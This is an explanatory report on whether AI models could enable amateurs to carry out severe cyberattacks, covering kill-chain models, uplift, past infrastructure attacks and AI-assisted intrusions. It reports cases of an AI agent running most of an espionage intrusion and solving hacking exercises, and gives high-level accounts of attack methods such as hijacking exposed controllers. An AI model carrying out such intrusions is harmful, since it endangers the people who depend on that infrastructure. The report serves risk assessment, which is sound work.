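# Can AI enable amateurs to carry out severe cyberattacks? The evidence and the capability levels

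## The claim and the terms it uses

A cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to break into, disrupt or damage computer systems. People with little skill carry out many of them, mostly against badly protected targets. An attack that cuts off a region's electricity is much harder and has required trained people, money and time. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now write convincing messages and working programs. AI developers and governments have asked whether these models could substitute for that training.

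In May 2024 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The framework lists "critical capability levels", points at which a model may pose heightened risk unless its developer takes countermeasures. To set these levels, the company identified the main ways a model could cause severe harm in a given field, then the minimum capabilities a model would need to play a part in that harm. One of the cybersecurity levels is "cyber enablement level 1", which a model reaches when it is "capable of enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks". The framework's example is an attack that disrupts critical national infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, fuel, transport and health whose loss would seriously harm a country.

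Google DeepMind argued in 2024 that severe attacks on high-impact targets demanded a lot of expertise and effort at every stage. It said that models could help amateurs past the difficult steps as they got better at generating text, programming, using software tools and understanding attack strategy. This was a claim about future models, since *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described the risks as beyond the reach of models at the time. The company has since reworded the level, but the 2024 version is still the plainest statement of the question.

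The argument also depends on the premise, which Google DeepMind did not state, that missing expertise is what keeps amateurs from carrying out severe cyberattacks. That may be true, but fear of arrest or a lack of motive, money or access to the right equipment could also hold people back, and a model that explains things well removes none of those barriers.

### Amateur, sophisticated, severe

Google DeepMind did not define "amateur". Its biological entries describe an expert as someone with a PhD or above, but the cyber entry has no equivalent description. A reasonable reading of "amateur" is a person without professional training or experience in attacking computer systems, and "novice" means the same. This group still ranges from a teenager who has never written a program to a software engineer with ten years' experience who has never broken into a system.

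Researchers and governments differ on who counts as an amateur. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) divided attackers into three groups in its January 2024 forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. The lowest group, with "novice cyber skills" and limited resources, consisted of less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause). These people already hack, unlike volunteers in an experiment who have never tried. Amateurs are far below the top three levels of the attacker scale used by the research organisation RAND, which are, in ascending order, crime syndicates and insiders, leading state-sponsored groups, and the few operations that are top priorities for the most capable states.

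"Sophisticated" is a less reliable term, because victims have reasons to apply it to the attacks they suffer. A company that has lost its customers' data looks better if the intruders were highly skilled, and its insurance claim may look better too. The Belfer Center's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* makes this complaint and compares two cases from 2015. TalkTalk, a British telecommunications company, called one of its breaches "sophisticated and coordinated". In at least one of its breaches that year, the intruders reportedly used a method that was many years old and that basic precautions block, and police arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old. The Equation group, probably a division of the US National Security Agency, had learned enough about the hard drives of 12 leading manufacturers to hide code that survived a complete wipe of the disk. Both operations succeeded,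 so an attack's success doesn't show that it was sophisticated.

The paper instead looks at how the attackers worked. It borrows six headings from David Aitel, a former NSA operator: where the tools come from, how the operators use them, how they communicate over the network, how much they test, how well they hold on to access, and how well they keep one operation hidden when another is discovered. It adds speed, mistakes and the scope of the mission.

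Severity describes an attack's outcome, which doesn't always match its sophistication. Equation's hard-drive code was about as sophisticated as anything on record, but researchers believe its operators used it only five times, on carefully chosen targets. Its purpose was lasting access, and it caused no blackouts. By contrast, most ransomware incidents (in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment) result from poor basic security rather than clever technique, according to Industrial Cyber's *UK NCSC report warns of increased ransomware threat with rise of AI*. Skilled attackers also have good reason to use simple, publicly available tools, which cost less and make it harder for investigators to tell who was behind the attack.

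The difference between sophisticated and severe attacks matters for the 2024 level, because its definition requires attacks to be both, while the reasoning beside it refers only to severe attacks. If an amateur with a model's help used a crude method to shut down a badly protected water utility, the attack would be severe, but on a strict reading it would not count because it was not sophisticated.

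The word "sophisticated" does, however, limit the enablement level to attacks on well-defended targets. Google DeepMind covered attacks on organisations with weak security in a neighbouring entry, "cyber autonomy level 1". It accepted there that individuals with limited expertise can already harm such organisations, and its concern was that automation would make these attacks cheap and allow them on a large scale. But some infrastructure is poorly defended, so the two entries overlap. The company also set no numerical threshold for "severe", and disruption to critical national infrastructure could mean anything from an hour without power in one town to a week without it across a country.

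### The seven stages of an intrusion

Google DeepMind's phrase for the full course of an attack was the "cyber kill-chain", a term that comes from the military. US targeting doctrine has a sequence of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Three analysts at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted the idea to computer intrusions and arrived at seven stages:

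1. **Reconnaissance.** The attacker picks a target and studies it: who works there, whom they know, what technology they use.
2. **Weaponization.** The attacker prepares a hostile program and something to carry it, such as an ordinary-looking document.
3. **Delivery.** The package reaches the target. In Lockheed Martin's own records for 2004 to 2010 the usual routes were email attachments, websites and USB sticks.
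4. **Exploitation.** The hostile code runs, either because of a flaw in the software or because somebody fell for a trick.
5. **Installation.** The attacker leaves a program behind that keeps the way in open.
6. **Command and control.** The compromised machine makes contact with the attacker, who can now steer it from outside.
7. **Actions on objectives.** Only at this point can the attacker do what the intrusion was for. Usually that means stealing data. It can also mean altering data, putting systems out of action, or moving on to other machines in the network.

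The stages require different skills. Reconnaissance is mostly patient reading, and making a good lure takes some understanding of people. Exploiting a software flaw takes technical knowledge of that software. The last two stages require the ability to navigate an unfamiliar network without drawing attention, and Hutchins and colleagues observed that the intruders they studied did this by hand.

They called it a chain because a failure at any stage stops the whole attack. Suppose, for illustration, that an amateur has a 90 per cent chance of getting through each of six stages and a 5 per cent chance at the remaining one. The attack then succeeds about 2.7 per cent of the time (0.9⁶ × 0.05). A helper who made the six easy stages certain would raise that only to 5 per cent, while one who raised the chance at the hard stage to 50 per cent would raise it to about 27 per cent. The hard stage is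 the bottleneck, the stage where most attempts fail or most of the cost falls, and a model's value to an attacker depends largely on whether it helps there.

Real attacks are more complicated than this multiplication. Attackers can try again, and the intruders in Lockheed Martin's account did so for years. Defenders also learn from each attempt, because replacing every tool and server between attempts is expensive and attackers tend to reuse some of them. The model was built for defenders and based on the behaviour of well-resourced professionals who wanted secrets, so it gives a good list of what has to go right but doesn't measure how hard each item is for a beginner.

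### Office networks and physical machinery

Much critical infrastructure uses two kinds of computer systems. Information technology (IT) handles email, documents, accounts and customer records. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, such as pumps, breakers, valves and turbines. An IT outage may cost a business a great deal of money, but manipulating an OT system can break the machinery itself or cause the safety systems that protect staff to fail.

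The seven-stage model covers little of this second half, so *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) extends it to two stages, each with its own steps.

Stage 1 is roughly the Lockheed Martin chain. To a defender it looks like espionage, and an ordinary data theft would end with this stage. The attacker breaks into the office network, secures a connection and explores. Companies keep engineering information on their business networks, so the attacker can find a surprising amount of what they need to know about the plant there.

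In stage 2 the attacker develops, tests and carries out an attack on the machinery. The attacker usually works from the stolen information on their own premises, where defenders can hardly see them, and development may take long enough to leave a considerable gap after the break-in. They then test the attack on similar or identical equipment, and for the more serious effects they may have to acquire the physical hardware. When they carry out the attack, they may also feed the plant's operators false readings to hide it. Assante and Lee add this stage because every industrial system reflects the process it controls and the decisions of the engineers who designed it. An attacker who wants a particular physical effect has to understand that process, which takes more than general hacking skill. The people behind Havex, a campaign that gathered data from thousands of industrial sites over at least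 three years, completed stage 1 but, as far as anyone had documented by 2015, never began stage 2.

For an amateur, entering the office network of a power company would be only half the job, and probably the easier half. Some attacks require less, however. Assante and Lee rate simply disrupting a control system as significantly easier than manipulating the process in a planned way, although even a crude attack needs some testing. An attacker can skip stage 1 if the operator has connected control equipment directly to the internet, or if a supplier has already exposed the relevant information. An attacker can also do damage by accident, because merely searching for devices on an industrial network may interrupt communications that the plant depends on. Some infrastructure also fails without anyone touching the OT. For example, a hospital that cannot open its patient records is in serious trouble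 even if all its machines still work.

### Uplift, and the baseline it starts from

"Enabling" is the last part of the claim, and researchers usually study it as *uplift*: the improvement in what a person can achieve with AI compared with the same person without it. The tools and help available without the AI under assessment form the *baseline*. For a given task,

uplift = P(success with the model and the baseline) − P(success with the baseline alone).

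A person's first attempt at a task affects their second, so experimenters compare different groups of people. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, randomly gave half their participants AI tools and put the other half in control groups without them. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices using language models for biology tasks with novices using only the internet.

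The answer can depend on the baseline a model is compared with. A would-be attacker already has search engines, free hacking tools, other AI models and a criminal market in which skilled groups sell their services. A new model may offer large uplift over a search engine but almost none over a free model released six months earlier. In Google DeepMind's entry for biological amateurs, the test is whether a model increases their ability to cause harm "compared to other means". Its cyber entry lacks this phrase, so it can be read as an absolute test (can an amateur with this model do it?) or as a comparison (can an amateur do it only with this model?). A model might pass the absolute test without adding anything to what amateurs could already do.

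The size of an uplift also means little without its starting point. An attacker who goes from one success in a thousand attempts to one in a hundred has improved tenfold but still nearly always fails. In its 2024 table, the NCSC forecast "significant uplift (from low base)" for the least skilled attackers in deceiving people and obtaining passwords, but no uplift in lateral movement, which is spreading from the first compromised machine to others. The forecast covered only the period to 2025, but it illustrates how a person can improve greatly at one stage and remain stuck at a later one.

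People also use "uplift" for three different things. A model can make someone capable of an attack that they couldn't carry out before. It can make an existing attacker faster, which may mean more attacks but no new attackers. Or it can do the work itself. In their trial, Aguirre and colleagues looked separately at time saved, and they distinguished "onboarding" uplift, which gets a beginner started through basic skills and motivation, from "execution" uplift, a boost across all the tasks. Only the first of the three uses, a newly capable attacker, is plainly what Google DeepMind meant by enabling an amateur. AI could also enable amateurs indirectly. In its May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the NCSC expected skilled criminals to package AI tools and sell them as a service, so novices would be using tools that experts had prepared.

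The terms are hardest to apply when the model does the work itself. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that plans, acts, reads the results and continues with little human direction. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the exercises from the earlier trial to Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It solved each of them in under an hour, on instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. The exercises were practice puzzles on passive systems, which are very different from a defended power grid. Still, a person who types such instructions learns nothing and remains an amateur, yet can do things with the agent that they could not do alone. Google DeepMind's definition covers this case. It counts as a model's capabilities whatever the model could do after foreseeable further training,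 or with added software that turns it into a working system, and an agent is a model with such software added.

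## What past attacks on infrastructure required

The argument that AI could enable amateurs to carry out severe attacks assumes that such attacks have needed experts. Large, specialised teams carried out the best-documented attacks on industrial equipment. Less skilled people have also attacked infrastructure, and how much harm they did helps to test the assumption. Nobody has reported that AI played a part in any of these attacks.

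### Four attacks by specialist teams

Stuxnet was a program that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran in about 2009 and 2010. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), by Falliere, O Murchu and Chien of the security company Symantec, estimated that the code took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. It also judged that the team would have needed a replica of the plant's control equipment for testing. Symantec later found an earlier version with traces going back to November 2005, so the whole project probably took much longer than six months.

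Building Stuxnet required people who could exploit Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed, people who could program industrial controllers, and somebody who understood how changes in speed affect a centrifuge. In a 2010 study of inspectors' records, Albright, Brannan and Walrond of the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. But Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing, and Stuxnet spread far outside the plant, which helped researchers discover it.

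On 23 December 2015 attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. According to Dark Reading's *Lessons From The Ukraine Electric Grid Hack*, they used stolen passwords to operate the control systems remotely. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) called it the first publicly acknowledged power outage caused by a cyberattack and traced the operation back at least six months. ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial systems, reported in 2016 that the attackers hit three electricity companies within 30 minutes of each other and that several people operated the breakers remotely. Analysts at SANS, a security training institute, noted that the attackers also kept dispatchers from seeing the state of the grid and tried to delay the repair by wiping servers.

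US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in October 2020 over a series of attacks, including this one. According to the indictment, the officers had different jobs, such as writing malware, preparing deceptive emails and researching targets. Even so, Ukrainian crews went to the substations and restored power by hand within hours, although ICS-CERT found the companies still working under constraints two months later. The attackers had also entered three other organisations without disrupting their operations.

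A year later, in December 2016, an attack on a transmission substation cut the power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. This time the attackers had written software, known as Industroyer or CrashOverride, that could send commands to grid equipment directly. Writing it required programmers who knew the electricity industry's communication standards. Public reports don't agree on how long the preparation took.

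The attackers may have wanted a much longer outage. Joe Slowik of the industrial security company Dragos argued in *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2019) that they meant the blackout to be only the first step. In his reading, they expected the operators to restore power by hand and tried to first disable the devices that protect the lines from dangerous currents. Restoring power without that protection could have damaged equipment that takes a long time to replace. A programming mistake made this part of the attack fail. Slowik inferred the aim from the code and the order of events, so it is less certain than the outage itself.

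In the fourth case, in 2017, attackers installed a program called Triton on a more dangerous target, the safety system of a refinery in Saudi Arabia. A safety system is a separate set of controllers that shuts a plant down when a quantity such as pressure or temperature leaves its safe range. The security company FireEye, which investigated, reported in 2019 that the intruders had spent almost a year in the networks before they reached the engineering computer for the safety system. Its earlier report noted that the controllers used a protocol with no public documentation, so the attackers had probably worked it out themselves. The attackers also needed hardware and software that few people can obtain.

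In March 2022, the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment that named an employee of a Russian state research institute as one of the attackers. It alleged that the program would have let them damage the refinery and injure people nearby. Instead the program caused a fault, and the safety system twice shut the refinery down, as its designers intended. The plant lost production, but there was no explosion or release of gas. The second shutdown led to the investigation that exposed the operation.

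All four attacks required teams with several specialisms, and preparation took at least six months in the cases where investigators could date it. The effects were still smaller than this effort would suggest. The two attacks that seem to have aimed at the worst physical damage both failed because of the attackers' own mistakes, so even well-funded professionals found such damage difficult to cause.

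These cases don't prove that a severe attack must be this hard. A government that employs experts will use them whether or not an attack requires them, and some of the effort went into secrecy, which an attacker who only wants damage may not care about. The same Russian group has also become faster. Mandiant, another security company, reported in 2023 that the group had caused a power cut in Ukraine in October 2022 with tools already present in the victim's control system. It estimated that the group could have developed the industrial part of the attack in as little as two months. But the group already had years of practice attacking Ukraine's grid.

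### Why the industrial stage is hard

Most of the extra difficulty is in the second stage of the industrial kill chain, the attack on the machinery, partly because plants differ. A flaw in an office program works in much the same way on millions of computers, but two water plants with identical controllers may have different pumps, pipes and wiring, and their engineers will have written different instructions for each. Stuxnet's code stayed inactive unless it found a particular arrangement of motor drives. An attacker who has studied one plant thoroughly may therefore have to start again at the next.

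Attacks on infrastructure are also hard to practise. Someone learning to break into office networks can set up a few old computers at home, but a refinery's safety controllers are expensive and their suppliers know most of the buyers. Some equipment is sold second-hand, and simulators exist, but neither reproduces the behaviour of a whole plant. An attacker who cannot test elsewhere has to test on the target. The Triton team tested much of its work beforehand, but faults at the refinery still exposed the attack.

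The attacker must also understand the physical process. For example, a hypothetical water tank holds 1,000 cubic metres, is 70 per cent full and has a pump that adds 100 cubic metres an hour. If an intruder switches the pump on and nobody uses any water, the tank overflows after three hours. If the town is using 60 cubic metres an hour, it overflows after seven and a half hours, which gives workers more time to notice. The overflow would flood a field, but poisoning the town would be far harder, because the intruder would need to know how much chemical the dosing pump can deliver, how far the tank dilutes it, how long the water takes to reach the taps and which sensors it passes on the way. Many plants also have physical protections, such as relief valves, that no computer controls.

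The well-known incident in Oldsmar, Florida, is poor evidence of what an amateur can do, because it may not have been an attack. In February 2021 the local sheriff announced that an intruder had raised the setting for lye, a caustic chemical, in the town's water to about 100 times its normal level. An operator reversed the change at once. The sheriff said that even otherwise, the water would have taken more than a day to reach the public and would have gone through other checks. The FBI later said it could not confirm that an intrusion had caused the change, which may have been an employee's mistake.

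Finally, operators can often run the equipment by hand, as the Ukrainian crews did. To cause a lasting effect, the attacker then has to break something or keep the staff out. Manual operation works only if enough workers still know how to do it.

In two court cases, the attacker already knew the plant from past work. Vitek Boden had worked for the contractor that installed the sewage controls in Maroochy Shire, Australia. In 2000, after the council turned him down for a job, he repeatedly sent false commands to the pumping stations by radio and released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks and waterways. A Queensland court sentenced him to two years in prison. In 2019 Wyatt Travnichek, a former employee of a rural water district in Kansas, logged in remotely and shut down processes that clean and disinfect the water. He was 22 when prosecutors charged him, and he pleaded guilty.

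Neither man needed a team or much hacking skill. Each knew the system from his work, and Travnichek's job had included logging in remotely to monitor the plant. That knowledge and access were enough to do local harm. This supports the view that lack of knowledge about the plant holds outsiders back, but it also means that a resentful employee is a more plausible attacker than a skilled outsider.

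### Severe harm without touching the machinery

Some attackers have skipped the industrial stage. In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide locked computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company's chief executive told a Senate committee that the intruders had entered through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. The FBI and CISA, the US agency for infrastructure security, said in their advisory that they had no indication that the criminals had reached the operational technology.

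Colonial shut the pipeline down itself, as a precaution, and restarted it five days later. Motorists emptied filling stations across the south-east, and the company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. The attack caused regional harm using an ordinary method. DarkSide appears to have caused far more disruption than it intended, since it announced afterwards that it wanted to make money, not to create problems for society.

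The same month, another criminal group disabled the computers of Ireland's public health service. A 2021 review by the accounting firm PwC, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE*, traced the intrusion to an infected email attachment that a staff member had opened eight weeks earlier. Hospitals across the country cancelled appointments and went back to paper, and full recovery took about four months. PwC judged that the attackers had used relatively well-known techniques and the health service had missed several warnings before the criminals locked its files.

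These two attacks are strong evidence that severe harm does not always take specialists in industrial systems, but weaker evidence about what amateurs can do. The groups were working criminals who had practised on many earlier victims, and moving through a national health service's network for weeks takes skill. But DarkSide rented its program to other criminals for a share of the ransom, so attackers did not have to be able to write the software. A beginner could have bought that part of the expertise without AI, if the group had been willing to trust them.

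### Simple attacks on exposed controllers

Attackers can also reach the machinery directly when its owner has left it open to the internet. In November 2023 the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, found a political message on the screen of a controller that regulated water pressure for two nearby townships. Staff switched to manual operation, and the water kept flowing. The attackers called themselves CyberAv3ngers, and US agencies link them to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Many of the controllers they attacked still had their factory password or no password.

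*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA, NSA and others, 2026) reports that that campaign compromised at least 75 devices. Programmable logic controllers are small industrial computers that control pumps, valves and motors. In western Ireland, customers of a small water scheme lost their supply for two days after its controller stopped working.

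SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* quotes an executive who said that the group in 2023 was "simply changing default passwords" and displaying political messages. The agencies' account suggests that the attacks took more skill, since it says the attackers also wrote their own instructions for the controllers and replaced the originals. An amateur could probably have displayed the messages. Writing working instructions for a controller takes some training, although these don't seem to have required much knowledge of water treatment.

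The January 2024 attack on the water system in Muleshoe, Texas, is closer to the work of amateurs. Cyber Army of Russia Reborn posted a video of somebody changing settings on the town's control screen, and a water tank overflowed for more than half an hour before staff took over manually. When the US Treasury sanctioned two of the group's members that July, it said the attacks in Muleshoe and nearby Abernathy had wasted tens of thousands of gallons of water. It also said the group's victims had escaped major damage because of the group's "lack of technical sophistication".

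In December 2025 US prosecutors alleged that Russian military intelligence had founded, funded and directed the group, and said that its members, at times more than 100, included juveniles. They also blamed the group for an attack on a Los Angeles meat plant that spoiled thousands of pounds of meat and caused an ammonia leak. The Virginia Department of Health's *Cybersecurity Awareness Month*, summarizing a federal alert, says that this group and similar ones have caused some physical damage through badly secured remote connections. Crude attacks can therefore be dangerous, but the attackers have little control over the outcome. People who don't understand a process are as likely to do more harm than they intended as to do less.

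A simple industrial tool caused more hardship in Lviv, Ukraine, in January 2024. Dragos reported that attackers sent false commands to a district heating company's controllers, and more than 600 apartment buildings lost heating for almost two days in freezing weather. The tool, which Dragos named FrostyGoop, used a common industrial protocol and was far simpler than Triton. The attack is perhaps the best evidence that the industrial stage is not always difficult. But the attackers had probably entered the network about nine months earlier, so the operation as a whole took patience and some skill.

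### The water attacks of July 2026

The most recent large case began in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July 2026, when attackers reached operational technology at more than 30 community water systems. According to the state IT agency, the incidents had similar timing, methods of access and targets (The Hacker News, *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline*, 2026). The state counted a system as "impacted" if investigators had confirmed malicious activity in its technology, which did not mean that every town had lost its water (Stengle and Tucker, *Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Systems Being Investigated*, 2026).

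Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, had the clearest loss of service. The attack shut down its well and treatment plant, leaving only the water already in the tower, and the city asked residents to use less. CBS News' *Cyberattack briefly shuts down Braham water plant* reports that the plant was running again in just under two hours, with no physical damage or effect on water quality. Plymouth, with about 80,000 people, lost communications with two water towers and several sewage pumping stations, but its crews kept the system running by hand. Maple Plain declared a local emergency but maintained service.

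The effects were worse elsewhere. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) describes incidents at utilities in at least seven states since 27 July, including flooding and a loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater into the pipes. The attackers had changed the addresses and passwords of exposed controllers, so operators could no longer monitor or control them. The damage depended on what each controller did and whether staff could take over manually. CISA (2026) reported that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems attacked in July, according to SC Media.

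An attacker can lock operators out by changing a controller's password, without understanding the process it controls, and can then look for similar exposed controllers elsewhere. The FBI and EPA observed that outside suppliers had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, which lets an attacker repeat a success. In The Bond Buyer's *Municipal water systems are hit by wave of cyberattacks*, Braham's mayor said that the towns using the same two exposed connections were the ones that got hit. These attacks are an exception to the rule that every plant is different, because the attackers could get into different plants in the same way.

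Counting these attacks as the work of amateurs would still be a mistake. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) reported that intelligence agencies thought Iran was likely responsible for the Minnesota attacks. President Trump said he did not believe this, and federal officials had still not formally linked Iran to the attacks by 19 August, according to Reuters' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked*. Minnesota has not published how the attackers got in. The methods described by the FBI and EPA look simple enough for a determined beginner, but finding and hitting dozens of systems in two days suggests organisation.

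The federal notices on the July water attacks do not mention AI, but a separate advisory on Siemens controllers, which NSA (2026) announced in August, mentions AI-generated scripts.

Iranian-affiliated attackers had already carried out more skilled attacks that year. According to the updated advisory from the FBI, CISA, NSA and others, they copied the files containing a controller's instructions, changed them and disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so that equipment could become unsafe without warning the operators. At one site, the altered file kept the ordinary functions working but overrode the instructions that maintained safe limits. An attacker needs to understand a plant to make that change well. Both types of attack began with easy access through an exposed controller, and attackers needed engineering knowledge only for what they did after getting in.

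In written testimony to Congress, the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said that Iran-linked incidents had mostly caused limited local disruption at poorly protected control systems, according to UA.News' *US Homeland Security Secretary says Iran carried out cyberattacks on infrastructure*. There may have been one larger case. Newsbomb's *Ιρανικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις κατά κρίσιμων υποδομών των ΗΠΑ*, a Greek report that relies on NBC, says that a cyberattack put a British power station out of action for four days in July and that a Western official suspected Iran. The report doesn't describe the method or any effect on customers, so it provides little evidence of how much skill the attack required.

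### Skill needed and harm done

The table sorts the main cases by how much skill each attack seems to have required, which may be less than the attackers had. These placements are judgements, particularly for the 2026 attacks.

| Skill needed | Brief or minor harm | Serious local harm | Regional or national harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic: changing settings on exposed equipment | Aliquippa 2023; Muleshoe 2024; Braham 2026 | Los Angeles meat plant 2024 | No known case |
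| Inside knowledge of one plant | Kansas water district 2019 | Maroochy 2000 | No known case |
| Experienced intruders using known methods | Many ransomware attacks | Lviv heating 2024 | Colonial Pipeline 2021; Irish health service 2021 |
| A team that includes industrial specialists | Triton 2017 | Stuxnet | Ukraine 2015 and 2016 |

An amateur without AI could already reach the first cell of the top row if the target were badly protected and the amateur were willing to break the law. They could also reach the next cell, but mostly by luck, because someone who doesn't understand the equipment can't predict what a change will do. Only people who have worked at the plant, or have help from someone who has, can reach the inside-knowledge row.

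Amateurs could carry out ransomware attacks of this kind only by joining or hiring a criminal group, which would supply most of the skill. The attacks on Colonial Pipeline and the Irish health service are the cases to worry about because they caused severe harm and the attackers needed no knowledge of industrial processes. A tool that replaced an experienced intruder's skill would be enough to put such attacks within an amateur's reach.

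## How writing, programming and tool use could replace missing skills

Writing, programming and tool use are the three main abilities in Google DeepMind's 2024 argument. Each could replace work that an attacker would otherwise have to learn to do or pay someone else to do. How much an ability helps an amateur depends on which stages of an attack it covers and what the amateur still lacks for the other stages.

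### Writing

Many intrusions begin with a message that persuades an employee to open a file or give up a password. A model can write that message fluently in a language the attacker doesn't speak, and respond if the employee replies. It can also translate an equipment manual or explain a notice about a software flaw. A beginner who doesn't know what an attack involves can ask the model for a plan.

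*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) lists ways Google had seen attackers use AI, such as researching a target's staff and technology, inventing company profiles and making fraudulent emails more persuasive.

But writing doesn't give the attacker access. A good email may get them a password, but they still have to use it. A model also can't explain what nobody has written down, and it can't explain the details of a particular plant unless the attacker has already stolen the plant's documents. An amateur often can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, while an engineer might notice the mistake at once.

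### Programming

Attackers need programs that work on the target's computers. A beginner can download a tool but, unlike an experienced attacker, can't find and fix the fault when it fails. A model that programs well can repair the tool or write a new one from a description.

Attackers commonly use AI to develop attack tools. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. In 69 per cent of them, the user was developing such tools, mostly malware. Anthropic picked accounts with enough detail to classify, so the proportion may differ among all misusers.

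Recent models can also find flaws in software, which used to require scarce experts. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026), Google's Carbon model scored 88.2 per cent on a test of finding flaws in real software and 54.8 per cent on a test of judging whether flaws can be exploited. Those tests ran without the model's safeguards, and Google planned to give only selected defenders access at first, so the scores don't measure what an amateur could do with the model.

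An amateur would lack the industrial hardware that the Triton attackers had for testing their program, and a model doesn't supply it. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) note in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that people who build software by describing what they want, without understanding the result, may later lose the time they saved because they have to fix increasingly obscure bugs.

Programming ability helps only partly with concealment. About 65 per cent of the accounts in Anthropic's sample used Claude to disguise files or information. Such disguises might get a program past a virus scanner, but they don't keep an intruder unnoticed for weeks in a monitored network. The figure also includes accounts whose disguises may not have fooled any defender.

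### Tool use

An amateur who gets only text and code from a model still has to carry out the attack. An AI agent can do that part too, in place of an experienced operator, because it runs commands, reads the error messages and tries again.

Tool use is probably the most important of the three abilities for an amateur, because it lets the AI carry out steps that the amateur couldn't complete from advice alone. RAND's trial of 2025 chatbots found no statistically significant uplift, but Sperisen and colleagues later saw an agent solve the same exercises with little guidance.

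Attackers have used models less at this stage, though that may be changing. Only 54 of the 832 accounts studied by Guru and colleagues used Claude for lateral movement, perhaps because few of the account holders ever got inside a network. In the second half of the year, tool-making fell by 12 per cent, while searching for user accounts inside a breached network rose by 8.9 per cent.

In an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the operators connected Claude Code to openly available security tools and had it carry out most of the attack, from reconnaissance to stealing data. Campus Technology's *Cybersecurity Researchers* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point documented intrusions in which AI ran thousands of commands with minimal human direction. Check Point sells protection against such attacks, and the number of commands doesn't show how skilled the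 attackers were. The espionage group had to build its own software around the model, which an amateur would struggle to do, but someone could package and sell that software.

An agent needs a way in, such as a stolen password or an exposed machine, and somebody has to pay for the accounts and servers it uses. It also depends on failures that have minor consequences and are easy to interpret. A computer returns an error message within a second, and the agent can adjust. A chemical process may take hours to respond, its sensor readings may be misleading, and a wrong command may trip a safety system and alert the staff before the agent can try again. Trial and error can therefore replace skill with a computer network more easily than judgement about a physical process.

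### Multiplying the stages

The earlier calculation for a seven-stage attack is one case of a general formula. Let p₁ be the chance of completing the first stage, p₂ the chance of completing the second after the first has succeeded, and so on. The chance of completing the whole attack is then

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

With these definitions, the formula is always true. People assume that the stages are independent when they measure each stage in a separate test, or when they raise one probability without changing the others.

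The numbers below are invented. They describe an amateur who is good at studying targets, fairly good at breaking into them, and poor at what comes after the break-in.

| | Study the target | Get in | Build a working tool | Move through the network | Cause the intended effect | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.72% |
| Help with the tool | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.3% |
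| Help with movement | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.6% |
| Help with the first four stages | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 13% |

In both the second and third rows, the model raises the chance of success at one stage by 0.4. Raising that chance from p to q multiplies the overall chance by q/p, which is 1.8 for the tool and 5 for movement.

In the last row, the amateur is about 18 times as likely to succeed as without AI, but the attack still fails about seven times in eight. Even certain success at the first four stages would leave the overall chance at 20 per cent, because the chance of success at the last stage is still 20 per cent. For an attack on industrial equipment, the last stage is the one that requires knowledge of the plant.

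Multiplying factors works for estimating whether an attack will succeed, but it can hide early warnings because a single zero makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues scored the accounts by adding instead, so someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would still get a high score. They point out that their scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

### Retries, other routes and detection

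The attacker in the table gets only one attempt at each stage, which is unrealistic. If the amateur without AI can try ten times to move through the network, with a 10 per cent chance each time, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. This raises the overall chance from 0.72 per cent to 4.7 per cent. Ten tries without AI therefore help more than one try with the model that raised the chance at this stage to 50 per cent. An agent makes retrying easy, which may help an amateur as much as any gain in skill.

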